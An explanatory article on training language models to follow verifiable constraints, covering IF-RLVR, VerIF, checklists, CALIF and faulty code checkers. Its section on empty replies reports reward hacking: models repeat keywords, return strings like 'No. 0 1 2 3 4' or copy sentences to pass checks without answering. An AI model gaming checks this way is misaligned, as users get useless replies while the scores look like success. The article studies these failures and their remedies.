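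The researchers call their training method IF-RLVR. They attached up to six constraints to each request, taken from IFEval and the 29 new types, and used a list of contradictory pairs to avoid impossible requests. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 requests, and the model wrote 16 replies to each. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight graphics processors.

They applied this to a version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, that had already gone through preference training. Its accuracy rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The training carried over to constraints the model hadn't practised, but the model still failed more than half of IFBench. The transfer was also uneven, as accuracy on IFBench's constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while accuracy on counting rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

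Variety in training helped. Models that practised with up to five or six constraints per request did better than those that practised with up to three, even though neither test uses more than three. Models trained on one range of numbers in the constraints, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, did worse than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range itself.

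Rewording a constraint can make it harder for a model to follow. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for answers of an exact length. The models complied 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 33.8% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", although the target and checker were identical. Compliance also fell to 36.7% with a positive sentence that put the number at the end, so negative wording doesn't explain the whole effect. Zhan and colleagues didn't test whether IF-RLVR changes models' sensitivity to wording, but their result is a reason to vary each constraint's wording in training.

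Pyatkin and colleagues also used code checkers alone to train a version of Qwen2.5 that had only learned to predict text, with no earlier preference training or imitation of good replies. They had it reason before answering. The model learned to satisfy constraints, scoring 53.7% on IFBench, better than Tülu 3. But it was a poor assistant, scoring only 15.3% on school mathematics and 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the overall quality of a model's replies with that of another model's.

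### Adding a judge for soft constraints

In *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues added an AI judge to the code to check constraints such as tone. The judge, QwQ-32B, reasons at length before it gives a verdict. The code returns 1 if a reply meets all the constraints on length, format and keywords, and the judge returns 1 if it meets all the others. The reward is the average of the two. In the museum example, the judge would assess the price, the date and the tone, so the sock notice would earn 0.5 if the judge noticed the problem with the date and 1 if it didn't.

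Before training anything, the researchers tested this division of labour on pairs of replies in which one followed the instructions better. Code alone identified the better reply in 48.6% of pairs, QwQ alone in 37.4%, and the two together in 58.1%. These figures are low for a choice between two replies, presumably because a method got no credit when it gave both the same score. QwQ was especially poor at judging length and keywords, which code checks easily.

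The training data contained about 22,000 requests. To avoid unrealistic combinations of requirements, the researchers gave a language model existing replies and had it describe requirements that each reply already met. They then trained a version of Tülu 3 that had learned from example replies but not yet from preferences.

| Model | IFEval | CFBench (many types of constraint) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
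| Tülu 3 before preference training | 68.4 | 63.0 | 7.9 |
| The same, trained with VerIF | 84.5 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 79.7 | 72.0 | 39.9 |

The finished Tülu 3 was trained on about 271,000 preference pairs and some code-checked constraints. Training with VerIF matched or beat it on these two tests of constraints with far less data, but closed less than half the gap in overall quality. Training on the preference pairs had evidently taught the model something useful that wasn't on any list of constraints, or at least something that AI judges rate highly.

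#### Checklists compared with reward models

VerIF's researchers knew each constraint because they had added it, but ordinary users don't list theirs. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 requests from real conversations.

When the researchers simply asked the model for a checklist, it tended to repeat the request. They got better lists by first collecting replies of varying quality, then asking the model to list every way a reply could fail and give each a weight from 0 to 100. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored two new replies on every item, 25 times each, and the researchers averaged the scores. If the model was confident that a program could check an item exactly, it also wrote that program, and the researchers averaged the program's result with the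 judge's score.

The researchers labelled the reply with the higher weighted score in each pair as "chosen". They kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one checklist item, and used direct preference optimisation to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them. The training data had the same format as ordinary preference data, but the preferences came from checklist scores.

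For comparison, they trained the same model on choices made by two reward models, and by the same AI judge without a checklist.

| Source of the choices | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
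| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| AI judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows constraints, and the last two measure overall quality. Only the checklists improved all five scores. But Skywork's reward model, which predates Skywork-Reward-V2, scored higher than the checklists on both quality tests, by more than eight points on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too general, because checklists were better for following instructions but a good reward model was better for producing replies that judges prefer.

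The comparison with the AI judge is the most informative because the same 72-billion-parameter model did the judging in both cases. The model it trained improved when the judge had a checklist and got slightly worse when it didn't. The quality of the checklist also mattered, since lists that only restated the request brought no improvement on IFEval.

The method needs no raters, but scoring took 92 hours on eight high-end processors, compared with about three hours for training. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

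#### Checklists from experts

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave people a larger role. Experts wrote 1,645 requests and a checklist of up to 20 criteria for each. Many requests came at the end of long conversations or depended on standing instructions. The experts kept only requests on which a model had failed.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, needed many checklists for training, so they used a small set of expert examples to train a language model to write more. They trained a second model on human verdicts to judge whether a reply met each criterion. Training Llama 4 Maverick with these two models raised its score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 percentage points. The trained judge also led to better results than an ordinary AI judge.

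AdvancedIF counts a reply as a success only if an AI judge finds that it meets every criterion, so a gain of 6.7 points is substantial. But a test based on checklists can't measure improvements that the checklists don't cover.

### Full marks for an empty reply

A notice can pass all four of the museum's code checks and still be useless. For example, a notice with only the bullet points "Puppets", "Scissors" and "£4" passes because it is well under 120 words and has one price and no date.

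Models do find such solutions. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model had to work out the best price for potted flowers in at least 972 words, with certain keywords and some highlighted passages. After IF-RLVR, the model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned the flowers.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the problem in leading models too. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10 from a panel of three AI judges. When the request also required the reply to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker passed this reply, but the judges gave it 2. Among the leading models in the study, those that satisfied more of IFBench's constraints tended to give worse answers to the underlying requests.

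The researchers then measured how IF-RLVR affects the quality of replies. They trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters in five configurations, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well the replies answered the requests once the constraints were removed from the requests. On average, the models satisfied constraints in 44.9% of requests after training, up from 27.0%, but their quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

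Some loss of quality may be unavoidable when a model starts obeying constraints. A recipe that uses no word twice, for example, will be worse than an ordinary one and should be rated lower. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on requests where the model had already satisfied the constraints before training, and that loss was unnecessary. In one of the smaller models, the average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

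These ratings came from an AI judge instructed to value depth and creativity, so it may have penalised some replies merely for being short. That can't explain the rating of a reply like DeepSeek's, which didn't answer the request at all.

Checklists are vulnerable to the same problem. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. The researchers then added one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring the reply to address the request directly and suit its context. For the same purpose, He and colleagues added extra criteria.

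### Keeping replies close to normal answers

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy that needs neither a judge nor a reward model. They start from Bayes' rule. For a given request and set of constraints,

P(reply | request, constraints) ∝ P(constraints | reply, request) × P(reply | request)

The first factor on the right, which code checkers estimate, is high if the reply meets the constraints. The second is high if the reply is a likely response to the request without the constraints. IF-RLVR rewards only the first, so a model can be rewarded for a reply that meets the constraints but that hardly anyone would give.

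The model from before the training can estimate the second factor. Given the request without the constraints, it assigns a probability to each token of the new reply. The average logarithm of these probabilities measures how natural the reply is as an answer. A list of bold keywords scores low as an answer to a question about flowers.

Simply adding this measure to the reward gives the model a new way to inflate it, because repetitive text is very predictable. When the researchers tried this on a small model, its replies filled with repeated phrases, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

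Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards replies whose likelihood lies within a range. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without. The first reply sets the lower limit, and the second sets the upper limit.

| Likelihood of the new reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | Share of constraints met |
| Within the range | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if the reply meets any |
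| Above the upper limit | 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect, because GRPO compares replies within a group. If four replies all meet every constraint and two of them earn the bonus, their rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the natural replies and −1 for the others. Once a model can satisfy the constraints, the bonus determines what it learns. The bonus can't easily outweigh a violation, though, because breaking one constraint out of five lowers the reward by 0.2.

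| | Requests with constraints satisfied | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved the quality of replies but achieved less than half of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the missing gain probably had little value, since it came from replies nobody would want. On three checklist-based tests, including AdvancedIF, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in 14. Both limits were necessary. Removing the lower limit reduced the small model's quality to 2.16, and removing the upper one reduced it to 3.51.

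Penalising the model more heavily for diverging from its original behaviour was a simpler remedy, but it didn't work as well. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

CALIF uses the original model as its standard for a good answer. The method protects against empty and repetitive replies, but it doesn't check facts. If the original model confidently gives a wrong year for the *Mona Lisa*, a reply with the same wrong year will look natural and can earn the bonus.

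### Checkers that reject valid replies

Code can also be wrong about the constraint it checks. Vasileva examined all 55,962 failures reported by an earlier version of her benchmark's 30 checkers and found problems with 5,733 (10.2%).

Nearly two-thirds of the problems came from comments that models had added to their replies. A model would write an essay without the letter "j", then add a note saying it had avoided "j", and the checker would find the letter in the note. Such notes accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's reported failures on banned letters.

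Other problems came from formatting. One checker treated full stops inside code as the ends of sentences, so it could count eight sentences in a response that had five sentences and a piece of code. The full stops after the numbers in a numbered list also produced extra sentences. Another checker read the symbol that marks a heading as the first character of the text. For one type of logic puzzle, the checker accepted only one solution, although more than half of the puzzles had several valid ones.

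Some of these verdicts are debatable. A reply with a note about the letter "j" does contain a "j", and a museum that pasted the whole reply into a leaflet would print it. Vasileva also concedes that some failures over bullet style were arguably genuine. A careful developer would settle such questions in the request, for example by asking the model to mark where the text that counts begins and ends.

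Vasileva did this in the next version, which removed the two largest sources of error. It also introduced a new one, because some models quoted the instruction about the markers before answering, and the program extracted the quotation instead of the answer. Another bug caused 1,051 false failures on logic puzzles. Without it, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on those puzzles would have been 59% instead of 15%.

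She used these checkers to test models, not to train them. In training, such bugs would cause systematic error because they affect particular kinds of reply. A model trained with the faulty sentence counter would receive a lower reward whenever it included code, and might learn to leave code out.

How often checkers fail depends on what they check. Peng and colleagues found almost no mistakes in the simple programs that a language model wrote for VerIF. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.3% of its checkers were accurate. Its requests have about four hard constraints each, so if errors are independent, around 14% of requests would have at least one faulty checker. Checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software, is much harder. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checkers that language models had written for such work. Those written by the model Doubao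 Seed 2.0 Code passed 751 of 1,566 valid results and rejected 750.

Code checkers can be too lenient as well. In one of Vasileva's tests, a model had to write seven sentences whose word counts formed a palindrome, so that the first matched the last, the second matched the sixth, and so on. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted and revised its sentences, but miscounted by one word in two places and failed. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

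### Combining checks with preferences

A check measures only what somebody wrote down. The copied sentences met the constraint as Vasileva had written it, and the list of puppets, scissors and £4 meets the museum's. The museum never specified that the notice should say what a puppet workshop is, because no human writer would need to be told. Any rater would prefer the sock or the plain notice to the three-word list, without instructions and even if they couldn't list everything a notice should contain. Ratings can therefore capture requirements that nobody thought of, but raters may also favour bold text or overlook the date.

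Since the two signals fail in different ways, developers can use one to limit the other's mistakes. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this with a reward model trained on preferences. V is the reward from the code checkers and S is the reward model's score. They set a threshold of 7, roughly the average score, and used these rules:

- If V is above 0 and S is above 7, the final reward is V + 1.
- If V is above 0 and S is 7 or less, the final reward is V − 0.5.
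- If V is 0, the final reward is 0.

| Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Code checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Code checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combination restored most of the lost quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The museum's notices illustrate one possible reason. If each constraint has a weight of 1, the sock notice has a V of 3 and the plain notice a V of 4. If the reward model gives a high score to the sock notice but not to the plain one, their final rewards are 4 and 3.5, so the sock notice wins again despite its forbidden date. The high score is worth 1.5 points, while meeting a constraint is worth only 1. If each constraint had a weight of 2, the rewards would be 7 and 7.5, and the correct notice would win.

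Yoon and colleagues tested a gentler combination, in which a reply that met at least one constraint earned a bonus of 0.1 if an AI judge rated it above average. When the judge was much larger than the model in training, this method produced better-rated replies than CALIF. But CALIF's replies met more constraints and did better on most of the checklist-based measures, without the expense of running a judge.

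Developers can also use the two signals one after the other. Hong and colleagues train a model first on preferences for soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, and then on code checks for hard ones. They create the preferences without raters. They remove or reverse a soft constraint in a request, have a language model answer the altered request, and treat that reply as worse than a reply to the original. A version of Tülu 3 trained this way did about as well on IFEval as Gemini 2.5, a much larger model.

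The order of training also matters for hard constraints. Tülu 3 scored 85.8% on IFEval when Pyatkin and colleagues applied IF-RLVR before its preference training, and 89.7% when they applied it afterwards. But when training ends with checks, the model can drift towards empty replies. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models from before and after a final stage of training that included code-checked constraints. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

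### The work left for people

Someone still has to decide what to check. For IFBench, the researchers wrote the constraints or took them from users' suggestions, and experts wrote every criterion for AdvancedIF.

People also have to audit the checkers, partly because a checker's mistake can look like the model's. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in a set of checkers for software projects. At least 24 of them rejected correct work, and the researchers had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), researchers changed 19 of 41 checkers after an audit.

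Some audit disagreements are about conventions, not bugs. In *Logical AI OS* (2026), two auditors initially disagreed about 27 verdicts. They settled eight after one read the other's reasons. For the rest, the author had to rule on questions such as whether punctuation counts towards length and whether opening pleasantries are part of the answer. The auditors then agreed on all 27. Even a checker that follows such rulings needs maintenance, since newer models may format their replies in ways its author didn't foresee.

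Finally, people have to judge qualities that nobody has a criterion for, such as whether the story about the sock is funny. A developer could make this easier by running the checks first and showing raters only the notices that pass. Raters could then choose the notice they like best without counting words or looking for dates, and they would see a charming notice with a date in it only if the checks had missed the date.
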